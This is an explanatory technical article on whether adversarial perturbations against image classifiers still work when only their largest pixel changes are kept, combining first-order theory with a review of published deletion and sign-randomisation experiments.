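# Sparsified adversarial perturbations: does keeping only the largest pixel changes preserve an attack?

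## What an adversarial perturbation is and what it means to sparsify one

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, usually an image, that an attacker computes to make a machine-learning model fail. Most attacks change nearly every pixel slightly. Sparsifying a perturbation means undoing most of those changes and keeping only some, normally the largest. If the model still fails, a few large changes are enough for the attack to work. Otherwise, the attack depended on many small changes acting together. The question of whether a few large changes are enough also comes up for protective perturbations, which people add to their own pictures so that generative models cannot edit or imitate them properly.

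An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, gives each possible class a score, and picks the class with the highest score. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the numbers in a photograph by 0.007, some up and some down, and Google's classifier GoogLeNet then put the picture in a different class. On GoogLeNet's internal scale, 0.007 is the size of the smallest bit of an ordinary 8-bit image, which is too small a change for a person to see. The shifts changed the class because a gradient determined which numbers went up and which went down. Random noise of the same size would mostly have no effect, because the effects of its upward and downward shifts cancel.

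During training, an optimiser computes how the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, responds to each of the model's weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss responds to each number in the image. That list of sensitivities is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, and backpropagation, the procedure that training already relies on, supplies it cheaply. It has one entry per coordinate, meaning one colour channel of one pixel. The sign of an entry gives the direction in which to push that coordinate to raise the loss, and its size gives how fast the loss rises. Write δ for the perturbation, the attacked image minus the original. Multiplying gradient and δ entry by entry and adding up the products gives the first-order estimate of the attack's effect, which ignores curvature. (Goodfellow and colleagues blame the whole phenomenon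 on models that behave almost linearly.)

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. An attack succeeds when it pushes the margin below zero, because the model then misclassifies the image. The attack success rate is the share of images on which this happens, counting only images the model classified correctly before the attack. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) treats an adversarial example as meaningless if the model already misclassified the original image.

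### Four ways to measure size

An attacker with no limit could replace the whole image, so attacks either limit the size of δ or try to make it small. Four measures of this size are common. To illustrate them, we can use an image of five coordinates, with values between 0 and 1, and the perturbation δ = (0.06, −0.05, 0.04, 0.02, 0).

| Measure | Definition | Value for δ |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of non-zero entries | 4 |
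| L1 | sum of the absolute values | 0.17 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squares | 0.09 |
| L∞ | largest absolute value | 0.06 |

An L∞ or L2 limit tends to produce a dense attack because it allows small changes to every pixel. An L0 limit defines a sparse attack, which may change only a few pixels but by any amount. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) observes that L∞ attacks make very small changes but have to alter every pixel and channel, while L0 attacks tend to leave pixels whose colour clashes with their surroundings.

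L1 falls between the two and does not determine how sparse a perturbation is. The perturbations (0.17, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0.034, 0.034, 0.034, 0.034, 0.034) have the same L1 size, but the first changes one coordinate and the second changes all five. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) therefore separately reports the share of the L1 total held by the largest 1% or 5% of coordinates. In the earlier five-entry example, the largest coordinate holds 0.06 of 0.17, about 35%.

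### How three attacks produce a perturbation

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on GoogLeNet, takes the single step δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL). It moves every coordinate by ε, the most the L∞ limit allows, in the direction that raises the loss. No perturbation within that limit gives a higher first-order estimate of the loss, because moving a coordinate by less than ε makes the predicted increase smaller.

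Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step, so FGSM is its one-step case. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start from a random point inside the limit, move each coordinate a short distance along the sign of the gradient, and recompute the gradient at the new image. After each step they project back into the allowed set, which under an L∞ limit means clipping any entry of the perturbation that has gone past ±ε. Under an L2 limit, the step follows the normalised gradient instead of its signs, so it preserves the relative sizes of the gradient's entries (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018, *Prior Convictions*).

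In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) look for the smallest perturbation that works, without limiting its size in advance. Their L2 attack minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the target class. The value of f stops falling once the target class leads by a chosen amount κ. A larger c puts more weight on success and less on keeping the perturbation small, and Carlini and Wagner use binary search to look for a low c at which the attack still succeeds. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, they write the attacked image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimise over w, which can be any number.

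### When the size of an entry means something

Suppose the gradient at the five-coordinate image is (6, −5, 4, 2, 0). One L2 step of length 0.09 gives the δ in the table, while FGSM with ε = 0.05 gives (0.05, −0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0).

If we keep only the two largest entries of each perturbation, the choice is clear for the L2 perturbation, and those two entries account for 0.61 of a first-order estimate of 0.81, or 75%. In the FGSM perturbation, four entries tie for largest. Keeping the pair with the steepest gradients would preserve 65% of the estimate and keeping the pair with the shallowest would preserve 35%, but nothing in the perturbation distinguishes the pairs. A program that sorts by size will still return a "top 10%" for an FGSM perturbation, but which entries it includes depends on how it breaks ties.

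The exceptions to the tie make ranking by size even less useful. An attacked image must remain a valid image, so implementations clip it to the permitted range of pixel values, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. A pixel that is already almost white cannot take the full +ε, so its entry is smaller. Ranking by size would then discard pixels because they are bright or dark, regardless of how much they affect the model's output.

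PGD under an L∞ limit is not much better. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) reports that PGD, run to convergence on the small images of CIFAR-10, mostly ends on the corners of the allowed set, where every entry is +ε or −ε. Results on the larger photographs of ImageNet were similar. Because the entries at a corner are all the same size, sparsifying such a perturbation requires another way to rank them. The obvious candidate is the size of the gradient, which the sign function discards.

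In the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, a large entry does mark a coordinate to which the model is sensitive at the attacked image. At a minimum of ‖δ‖₂² + c · f, the gradients of the two terms cancel, so each entry δᵢ is proportional to −∂f/∂xᵢ unless the coordinate has reached 0 or 1. The perturbation is still dense. In *Structured Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) divided a photograph of an ostrich into blocks of 13 by 13 pixels and found that the Carlini-Wagner attack had altered almost all of them.

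### Four operations that end in a sparse perturbation

Truncation sets all but the largest-magnitude entries of a finished perturbation to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Keeping two entries of the example gives (0.06, −0.05, 0, 0, 0). The positions that remain non-zero are called the support, and their share of all positions is the retained fraction. Truncation measures how strength is distributed within one particular perturbation, which the attacker computed assuming all of it would be present.

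Truncation also makes the perturbation smaller. The L2 size of the example drops from 0.09 to about 0.078, so if the attack now fails, the cause may be the smaller size rather than the missing entries. Multiplying the remaining entries by 1.15 restores the L2 size and gives roughly (0.069, −0.058, 0, 0, 0). Truncating and then rescaling tests whether the remaining direction is good enough for an attack at the original L2 size. This rescaling isn't possible under an L∞ limit. A truncated FGSM perturbation still has entries of size ε, so scaling them up would exceed the limit.

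Re-optimisation keeps the locations of the retained entries but discards their values and solves for new ones. In a refinement of their attack, Xu and colleagues set entries below a threshold to zero, fix that pattern of zeros, and solve the attack again for the remaining entries. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack re-optimises repeatedly. After each run of the L2 attack, it excludes the pixel whose change contributes least by a first-order estimate, then runs the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, stopping when it finds no adversarial example. Re-optimisation tests whether the support, the set of retained locations, is enough for an attack under some choice of values. If truncation fails but re-optimisation on the same support succeeds, truncation failed because of the values it kept, not the locations.

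A true sparse attack has no dense perturbation to cut down. It chooses support and values together from the start, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes every attack under a pixel limit as a local search over that pair. The searches vary a good deal:

- Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, write δ as a set of values multiplied by a mask of zeros and ones, and update both with gradient steps.
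- Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, use no gradients. Their attack swaps random pixels in and out, gives each new one a random extreme colour, and keeps the swap only if the loss improves.
- *Fast LapSum* (2026) learns a score and a replacement colour for every pixel and changes the K pixels with the highest scores.

Researchers use sparse attacks like these to estimate how few pixels an attacker needs to change. That number depends on the model and the image, and may have little to do with any dense perturbation. Sparse attacks can also make larger changes to each pixel. A pixel in a truncated FGSM perturbation moves by at most ε, while a sparse attack may turn it from black to white. For a jump of that size, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the error of the first-order estimate by λC/2, where C is the number of colour channels and λ measures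 how quickly the gradient changes. This error can easily be larger than the estimate.

Editing a finished perturbation to meet a limit can give very different results from computing a new one under that limit. SparseFool and GreedyFool are designed to change few pixels but don't enforce a strict number, and Zhong and Liu report that the attacks' performance drops drastically when their output is cut down to a fixed pixel limit. Shirian and colleagues restricted large changes instead of removing small ones. Building this restriction into the optimisation gave a success rate up to 88 percentage points higher than clipping a finished perturbation. They point out that clipping removes part of the perturbation without letting the optimiser use it elsewhere. Truncation, which keeps only the largest changes, has the same defect, so a poor result after truncation is weak evidence that no sparse attack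 exists.

### Pixels or coordinates

An RGB pixel has three coordinates, and the "fraction changed" can refer to pixels or coordinates. Carlini and Wagner, and Zhong and Liu, count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs. *σ-zero* (2024), an attack that minimises L0, counts non-zero coordinates. An attack that keeps 10% of the coordinates changes between 10% of the pixels (if the kept coordinates come in complete triples) and 30% (if no two of them share a pixel).

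This ambiguity affects published percentages. *LP-BFGS attack* (2022) reports that 1,000 perturbed pixels in a 3×256×256 image are 0.51% of the total. That is correct if the total is the image's 196,608 coordinates, but 1,000 pixels would be 1.5% of its 65,536 pixels.

Croce and colleagues call limits on pixels and limits on colour channels two different threat models that are not directly comparable, and their own results bear this out. They ran Sparse-RS with a budget of 24 against two CIFAR-10 classifiers. With 24 pixels, the error rate under attack was 85.7% on a model trained to resist L2 attacks and 81.0% on one trained to resist L1 attacks. With 24 coordinates it was 63.4% and 38.3%. (These are error rates over all images, including those the model got wrong before any attack, so they run somewhat higher than attack success rates.)

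Truncation by pixel also requires a rule for ranking pixels, since each pixel has three entries. For example, a pixel that changes by (0.08, 0, 0) ranks above one that changes by (0.05, 0.05, 0.05) if the rule uses the largest entry, but below it if the rule uses the L2 norm.

### Any wrong answer or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a specific wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) explain in *Adversarial Examples* that untargeted attacks are easier because they have more ways to succeed. An attacker can build an untargeted attack by running several targeted ones and keeping the smallest perturbation.

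Whether an attack has a target class, and which one, can affect its results more than most other differences between experiments. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack succeeded every time against Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose input has 89,401 pixels. On average, it needed to change 48 pixels (0.05% of the image) when any wrong class would do, 410 (0.46%) when the target was a random class, and 5,200 (5.8%) when it was the least likely class. FGSM succeeded on every image when untargeted, on 2% with a random target, and on none with the least likely one.

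So a retained fraction means little unless we know whether it refers to targeted or untargeted success, and pooling the two would hide the difference. Truncating a perturbation can also turn a targeted success into one that is only untargeted. For example, an attacker may compute a perturbation to make the model label an ostrich as a unicycle, remove the small entries, and get an image that the model labels as some third class. The targeted attack has then failed, but the margin of the correct class is still below zero.

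## What theory predicts about the share of attack strength that survives

If a model were exactly linear, we could calculate the effect of truncating a perturbation δ from the gradient g, without running the model again. Each coordinate would add its own product gᵢδᵢ to the first-order estimate g · δ, so setting an entry of δ to zero would remove only that product. Neural networks are close enough to linear for this calculation to be a useful starting point, and it gives definite numbers to compare with experiments.

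### Many small changes adding up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples with a linear model that multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Because ε limits the change to each input separately, it can stay the same as n grows, and the total effect increases. Inception v3, for example, has 268,203 inputs. If changing each one raised a score by a hundred-thousandth of a point, changing all of them would raise it by 2.7 points.

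For logistic regression, which is linear up to its last step, FGSM finds exactly the most damaging perturbation within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on images attacked with ε = 0.25.

The total effect of a sign step probably grows more slowly than n, because a layer with more inputs usually has smaller weights (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018, *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*). Standard initialisation gives the weights a typical size of 1/√n, so the effect grows like ε√n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this for most common architectures at initialisation. In their experiments the dependence persisted after training, though strong regularisation weakened it. Square-root growth is still substantial. An image 224 pixels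 wide has 49 times as many coordinates as one 32 pixels wide, so the first-order effect at the same ε would be seven times as large.

If an attack's strength comes from a huge number of tiny contributions, keeping only the largest pixel changes should remove much of that strength. The amount lost depends on how unequal the contributions are.

### The share held by the largest entries

In an L2 step, δᵢ is proportional to gᵢ, so coordinate i contributes an amount proportional to gᵢ². In a sign step it contributes ε|gᵢ|. Dividing the contributions on the retained support S by the total gives the share of the first-order effect that truncation preserves:

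- **L2 step:** R = (sum of gᵢ² over S) / (sum of gᵢ² over all coordinates)
- **Sign step:** R = (sum of |gᵢ| over S) / (sum of |gᵢ| over all coordinates)

For the sign step, S holds the coordinates with the largest gradient entries. These two formulas gave the 75% and 65% in the earlier five-coordinate example. A coordinate with twice the gradient of its neighbour contributes four times as much to an L2 step but only twice as much to a sign step, so truncation weakens the L2 step less.

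To get numbers, suppose the gradient entries follow a normal distribution with mean zero. Measure them in standard deviations and keep those larger than t in absolute value. The retained fraction of coordinates is then p = 2(1 − Φ(t)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and integrating over the tails gives

- **Sign step:** R = e^(−t²/2)
- **L2 step:** R = p + √(2/π) · t · e^(−t²/2)

Keeping the top 10% means t = 1.645. The sign step then retains e^(−1.353), or 26%, of its effect, and the L2 step retains 0.10 + 0.34, or 44%.

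The truncated L2 step is √R times as long as the full one, so rescaling it to the original length raises the preserved share by a factor of 1/√R, from R to √R. For the top 10%, this factor is 1.51, which raises the share from 44% to 66%.

Real gradients may have more extreme entries than a normal distribution predicts. The Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, has heavier tails. Under it, the surviving share of attack strength is p(1 + t) for the sign step and p(1 + t + t²/2) for the L2 step, where t = ln(1/p).

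| Gradient entries | Coordinates kept | Sign step | L2 step | L2 step, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50% | 80% | 93% | 96% |
| Normal | 10% | 26% | 44% | 66% |
| Normal | 1% | 4% | 8% | 29% |
| Laplace | 50% | 85% | 97% | 98% |
| Laplace | 10% | 33% | 60% | 77% |
| Laplace | 1% | 6% | 16% | 40% |

Under either distribution, the smaller half of the entries contributes almost nothing to the effect of an L2 step. A random 1% of the entries would preserve only 1% of the effect on average. The largest 1% preserve far more, but still not nearly enough to sustain the attack by themselves.

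An attacker who can exceed ε can make up for the lost strength with larger changes. If the gradient entries are normally distributed, the top 1% of a sign step would need changes about 28 times as large to match the full attack. For an ε of 8 levels out of 255, those changes would be about 220 levels, nearly the whole range from black to white. Many pixels have no room for such a change, and a first-order estimate is hard to trust for changes that large.

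A single number shows roughly where a real gradient falls on this scale. In *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021), Cheng, Song and colleagues calculate the cosine of the angle between a gradient with D entries and its vector of signs:

cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√D · ‖g‖₂)

The cosine is 1 if all the entries have the same size, in which case keeping 10% of them preserves exactly 10% of the effect. It is about 0.80 for normal entries and 0.71 for Laplace entries. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the share of a sign step's effect that survives truncation is at most √p / cos θ under any distribution, where p is the fraction of coordinates kept. With a cosine of 0.8, the top 1% of coordinates hold at most 12.5% of the effect.

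Cheng and colleagues replaced the sign step with one that keeps entries proportional to the gradient until they reach the limit. Perturbations computed on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 on 29.4% of images with an iterated version of FGSM and on 41.9% with the new step. So the relative sizes that the sign function discards carry useful information, at least for attacks that must transfer to another model.

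### Why an attack can fail after losing very little

Attack strength varies by degree, but an attack succeeds only if its strength passes a threshold. Suppose an image starts with a margin of M and the full perturbation lowers it by T. The attack succeeds if T is greater than M. A truncated perturbation that preserves a share R of that reduction succeeds only if RT is greater than M, so R must be greater than M/T.

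An attack designed to find the smallest successful perturbation stops close to the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest score. T is then barely larger than M, so the required share is close to 100%. Keeping the larger half of an L2 perturbation's entries would preserve 93% of its strength, but the attack would still fail.

Carlini and Wagner control this slack with κ, the lead they require of the target class, and normally set it to 0. Suppose the target class starts 10 points behind, the model responds linearly and the gradient entries are normal:

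| κ | Total change produced | Share needed | Coordinates needed (L2 step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points | 100% | all |
| 10 | 20 points | 50% | largest 12% |
| 40 | 50 points | 20% | largest 3% |

The gradient has the same distribution in all three rows, so an experimenter could report that an attack needs all of its coordinates or only 3% of them, depending on a setting unrelated to how the attack's strength is spread across coordinates.

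Carlini and Wagner had a mild form of this problem when they converted their results to ordinary images, which required rounding each coordinate to a whole number from 0 to 255. Rounding removes any change smaller than half a level and slightly shifts the others, which degraded some attacks. They could repair these attacks by adjusting one pixel value at a time. For FGSM with ε = 0.1, or about 25 levels, rounding rarely affected success.

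FGSM and PGD are designed to raise the loss as far as a fixed limit on perturbation size allows, even when a smaller perturbation would have changed the class. This excess strength varies from image to image, so the success rate should fall gradually as truncation gets more severe. The excess may be large, since Ilyas and colleagues found that a one-step attack can succeed even when many of its gradient signs are random.

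Slack also depends on image size. If the effect of a perturbation grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, an ε that is only just sufficient on images 32 pixels wide has seven times the strength on images 224 pixels wide. With an unchanged margin, a seventh of that strength would be enough, and the top 5% of normally distributed gradient entries provide that much of a sign step's strength. A small retained fraction may therefore be enough on large images because ε is generous, even if the gradient is no more concentrated.

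### When the value of one pixel depends on another

In a curved model, removing one entry also changes what the others contribute. The next term in the approximation accounts for this:

change in loss ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry H_ab measures how quickly the gradient at coordinate a changes as coordinate b moves.

Two grey pixels with gradient (3, 2) and perturbation (0.1, 0.1) contribute 0.3 and 0.2 to first order, so dropping the second pixel leaves 60% of the effect. If H₁₂ = H₂₁ = 20, with zeros on the diagonal, the curvature term adds 0.2, for a total of 0.7. Dropping the second pixel then removes its own 0.2 and the 0.2 from the curvature term, leaving 0.3, or 43%.

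If H₁₂ and H₂₁ are −20 instead, the total is 0.3. Dropping the second pixel still leaves 0.3, so the attack loses no strength. The gradient is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) approximates the interaction between two parts of a perturbation by this same product, δ_a H_ab δ_b. It proves that multi-step attacks produce larger total interactions than single-step attacks of equal strength, assuming that the loss has no terms beyond the second order and that the perturbation does not switch any of the network's units on or off. This result suggests that the first-order shares should fit FGSM better than PGD, whose later steps exploit changes that the earlier steps made.

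Some of this curvature comes from the loss function and doesn't affect whether the class changes. In a two-class linear model trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, the margin is exactly linear but the loss is curved, and H is a multiple of ggᵀ. If truncation preserves a share R of the first-order term, it preserves only R² of the curvature term, or 19% when R is 44%. Truncation would therefore appear to weaken the attack more when measured by the loss than by the margin, even for the same model and images.

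In deep networks the distortion can be enormous. Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient of an attack objective based on the model's output probabilities averaged 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, about half a million times larger. The probabilities barely change at first because the model is so confident. The scores from which the model computes them behave much more regularly, so the margin is better for testing these predictions.

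### How nearly linear the models are

Carlini and Wagner measured the target class's score along a straight line from each original image to its adversarial version. On the first 1,000 test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and of CIFAR-10, the score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

The result supports linearity, but a clearly nonlinear score can also reach a correlation of 0.9. A score that rose with the square of the distance would have a correlation of 0.97 with distance, yet would make only a quarter of its total change by the halfway point. Moving along the straight line also scales every entry of the perturbation by the same factor, whereas truncation deletes some entries and keeps the rest at full size. Positive and negative interactions could cancel along the line but no longer cancel once half the pixels are removed.

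To first order, an attack of size ε raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂ under an L2 limit and by ε‖g‖₁ under an L∞ limit. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that average gradient norms closely matched measured vulnerability across models. Penalising the gradient norm during training also had much the same effect as training on adversarial examples, as the first-order approximation implies. The approximation therefore seems to work well for whole perturbations averaged over many images, but it may not work as well for half a perturbation on a single image.

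### How unequal real gradients are

The table assumed normal or Laplace entries, and few measurements show which is closer. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether gradients are sparse because they wanted to estimate them with compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from few measurements if a small number of components hold most of it. For 5,000 ImageNet images and a normally trained Inception v3, they plotted the share of the gradient's L2 weight in its k largest entries and found no significant sparsity. They did not find it in wavelet or principal component representations either, so truncating in one of those would probably not help much.

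This rules out a gradient concentrated almost entirely in a handful of pixels, but the shares in the table remain possible because normally distributed entries are not that concentrated. Their largest 10% hold less than half of the sum of squares.

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) plots histograms of gradient magnitudes for 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and at random points near those images. It describes the magnitudes as fairly concentrated, with exceptions. For one MNIST image they all lay between 0 and 0.002, while for one CIFAR-10 image they ranged from 0 to about 0.055.

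If the magnitudes cluster around a common value, truncation should remove even more of the attack's strength than the normal distribution implies. But magnitudes in a narrow range near zero can still differ by a large factor. For example, 0.0001 and 0.002 both fit in the MNIST range, and the second is twenty times the first. The retained share depends on such ratios, so these histograms are weaker evidence than a direct measurement of the share.

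Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, tends to make gradients sparser. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* by counting small entries and by Hoyer sparsity, which for a large image is almost exactly 1 − cos θ. In their theoretical explanation, an L∞ attack does damage in proportion to ‖g‖₁, so training against it acts as an L1 penalty on the gradient, which favours gradients with many entries at or near zero. Their proof covers two-layer networks in the limit of unlimited data, unlimited width and vanishing ε.

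An earlier paper, *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018), found the same tendency when it compared models using the Gini index. The index is 0 if all entries have the same size and approaches 1 if only one is nonzero. It is 0.41 for entries drawn from a normal distribution and 0.50 for entries drawn from a Laplace distribution. The paper applies the index to attribution scores, which estimate how much each input contributed to the model's answer, so its values do not translate directly into shares of an attack.

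The largest entries should therefore account for a larger share of an attack's strength on an adversarially trained model than on an ordinary one. Truncated attacks won't necessarily succeed more often, because adversarial training also reduces the attack's total effect and leaves less strength to spare.

The share that survives also depends on whether one counts pixels or coordinates (the individual color values within a pixel). *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compares two Swin Transformers, one trained adversarially and one trained with a penalty on the gradient's size. Over 1,000 images, the adversarially trained model had more gradient entries very close to zero, and almost all of the difference came from the green channel. An attacker counting coordinates could leave those green values unchanged and lose almost no attack strength, but one counting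 pixels would gain little, because the red and blue values of the same pixels may still matter.

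## Experiments that keep only part of a perturbation

The direct way to test these predictions is to take finished perturbations, delete their smallest entries in steps, and record the attack success rate after each step. Deleting random entries, and deleting the largest first, would serve as controls. Nobody appears to have published such a curve for PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack, DeepFool (which moves an image towards the nearest decision boundary) or universal perturbations (each of which fools a model on many different images). The evidence for classifiers is therefore mostly indirect, from experiments that delete entries at random, rank them by something other than size, replace them with noise or round them away.

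For PGD, such a curve would be nearly meaningless because most pixels tie for the largest change. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) found that 86.9% of pixels had reached the L∞ limit after only seven steps, which leaves only the other 13% to rank by size. When the attack followed the raw gradient instead of its signs, only 59.1% of pixels reached the limit, many stayed at zero, and the attack was weaker. But the paper's own alternative to PGD had 70.6% of pixels at the limit and beat PGD, so having more pixels at the limit does not by itself make an attack stronger.

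### Deleting entries at random

The closest thing to a direct test comes from research on defences. Many defences try to clean an attacked image, which damages the photograph along with the perturbation. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, wanted to know how well cleaning could work at best, so they deleted parts of the perturbation itself and left the photograph alone. They attacked the classifier ResNet-152 on 10,000 ImageNet images, using FGSM and PGD with ε between 1 and 8 levels out of 255. They then set a random 30% to 80% of each perturbation to zero. (They do not specify whether they counted pixels or coordinates.)

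ResNet-152 classified about 79% of these images correctly without an attack and 11% under FGSM with ε = 8. Deleting half of the perturbation made almost no difference. Deleting 80% raised accuracy only to 17%, so the attack success rate fell from about 86% to about 78%.

Niu and colleagues conclude that perturbations are redundant, because half of one works as well as the whole. A simpler explanation is that ε = 8 is far more than FGSM needs. In a separate comparison on 1,000 images, they report the accuracy that intact FGSM perturbations leave:

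| ε (levels out of 255) | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% |
| 2 | 11.0% |
| 4 | 9.6% |
| 8 | 10.9% |

An attacker could shrink every entry from 8 levels to 2 with almost no loss of effectiveness. To first order, keeping a random 20% of the entries weakens an attack as much as shrinking all of them to 20% of their size. A random 20% of a sign step with ε = 8 should therefore be about as effective as a full sign step with ε = 1.6. Based on the table, accuracy should be between 11.0% and 16.4%. The measured accuracy is 17%, just above that range, so the first-order estimate works well here but slightly overestimates the strength of the remaining attack.

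Deletion has a larger effect when the perturbation is weaker. At ε = 1, deleting 80% of the FGSM perturbation brought accuracy back to about 50%.

FGSM also withstood deletion better than PGD, even though PGD is much stronger when intact and reduces accuracy to zero at ε = 8. Niu and colleagues attribute this to FGSM's larger perturbations, but the stronger interactions between pixels in PGD perturbations could also be a cause. Giving both kinds of perturbation the same L2 size before deleting anything would help separate the two explanations.

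Adding Gaussian noise to unattacked images had no obvious effect on accuracy, so the remaining entries of the perturbation must lower accuracy through their signs. Deleting patches of the perturbation, like deleting scattered entries, did not protect the model.

Another of their experiments suggests that which part of a perturbation is kept can matter more than how much. A wavelet transform splits a perturbation into one band of coarse structure and three bands of fine detail (horizontal, vertical and diagonal), each with a quarter of the coefficients. Removing any single band from a PGD perturbation left accuracy at 18% or below, usually near zero. When only the diagonal detail was kept, accuracy returned to 70–72% at every ε. FGSM gave similar results.

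A random fifth of an FGSM perturbation's entries did most of the damage of the full perturbation, while a quarter of the wavelet coefficients did almost none. This is probably because a random selection of entries keeps some of all four bands, including the ones the model is sensitive to. Deleting parts of a perturbation in a learned representation had an intermediate effect. Niu and colleagues ran the images through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and deleted parts of the perturbation in its compressed form. Removing 25% did not improve accuracy under PGD, and removing 75% raised it to about 48%.

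### Deleting the entries that matter least

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack*, deleted as many entries from each perturbation as they could while still fooling the model. They started from Sign-OPT, an attack that uses only the model's predicted class. It sends the model many slightly different images and uses the predictions to estimate the direction in which the decision boundary is closest.

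To find unnecessary entries in the finished perturbation, they set a small random group to zero and checked whether the image still fooled the model. They repeated this many times to score how unimportant each entry was, then used a binary search to find the cut-off that deleted the most entries without losing the attack. The remaining entries kept their values without re-optimisation, but entries were ranked by these trials rather than by size.

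For untargeted attacks under the L2 measure, the results were:

| Images | Queries to the model | Median L2 size | Entries deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,000 | 1.41 | 46.9% |
| MNIST | 14,000 | 1.08 | 30.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 0.24 | 33.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12,000 | 0.14 | 7.5% |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 4.76 | 28.6% |
| ImageNet | 160,000 | 0.32 | 10.2% |

(Zhou and colleagues call these entries pixels, but their definition counts every number in the input, so on colour images the percentages refer to coordinates.)

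The better the starting attack, the fewer entries could be deleted. This fits the earlier argument that an attack which stops at the decision boundary has no excess strength. Such an attack can still lose a third of its entries because Sign-OPT estimates the direction poorly when it has few queries. Many entries then contribute nothing, and some push the wrong way. Deleting an entry that pushes the wrong way strengthens the attack, so others that help a little can be deleted too. With more queries, the perturbation has fewer useless or harmful entries to remove.

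Zhou and colleagues could delete a smaller share of entries from targeted perturbations than from untargeted ones: 29.3% on MNIST, 8.5% on CIFAR-10 and only 1.8% on ImageNet. When they minimised the L∞ size instead, they could delete between 60% and 78% of the entries in untargeted perturbations. That may be because L∞ depends only on the largest entry, so shrinking smaller, useless entries does not reduce it.

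All these percentages probably underestimate how much of a perturbation an attacker could delete. At the 4,000-query budget, the ranking used only about 1,000 queries, which is very few for the thousands of coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image, let alone an ImageNet one.

### Correct signs for some coordinates, random signs for the rest

An attacker who cannot compute gradients has to estimate them, and Ilyas and colleagues tested how accurate the estimate must be. They ran FGSM on 1,000 random ImageNet images with ε = 0.05, or about 13 levels out of 255. They moved a chosen percentage of coordinates in the correct direction and the rest up or down at random. When they moved a random 20% of coordinates in the correct direction, the model misclassified more than 60% of the images.

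Half of the random signs match the gradient by chance, so here about 60% of all signs matched it and 40% opposed it. The misclassification rate appears to cover all 1,000 images, including those the model would have misclassified without an attack. When Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated the experiment, their ImageNet model misclassified 208 of 1,000 images before any attack. If the first model was about as accurate, 60% misclassification corresponds to an attack success rate of about 50%.

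Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly counted only images the model originally classified correctly, and added MNIST (ε = 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (12 levels). On all three datasets, correct signs for the 30% of coordinates with the largest gradients were enough to cause misclassification of about 70% of these images.

Both papers plot one curve for coordinates ranked by gradient size and another for coordinates picked at random. To first order, the ranked curve should rise faster, since the top 30% of normally distributed gradient entries account for 58% of a sign step's effect, and a random 30% account for 30%. But the success rate does not rise in proportion to the effect. On ImageNet, the top 30% should have almost three times the effect of a random 20%, but the success rate is roughly 70%, compared with roughly 50%. A small effect is enough to make the model misclassify images with small margins, while the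 remaining images need a much larger one.

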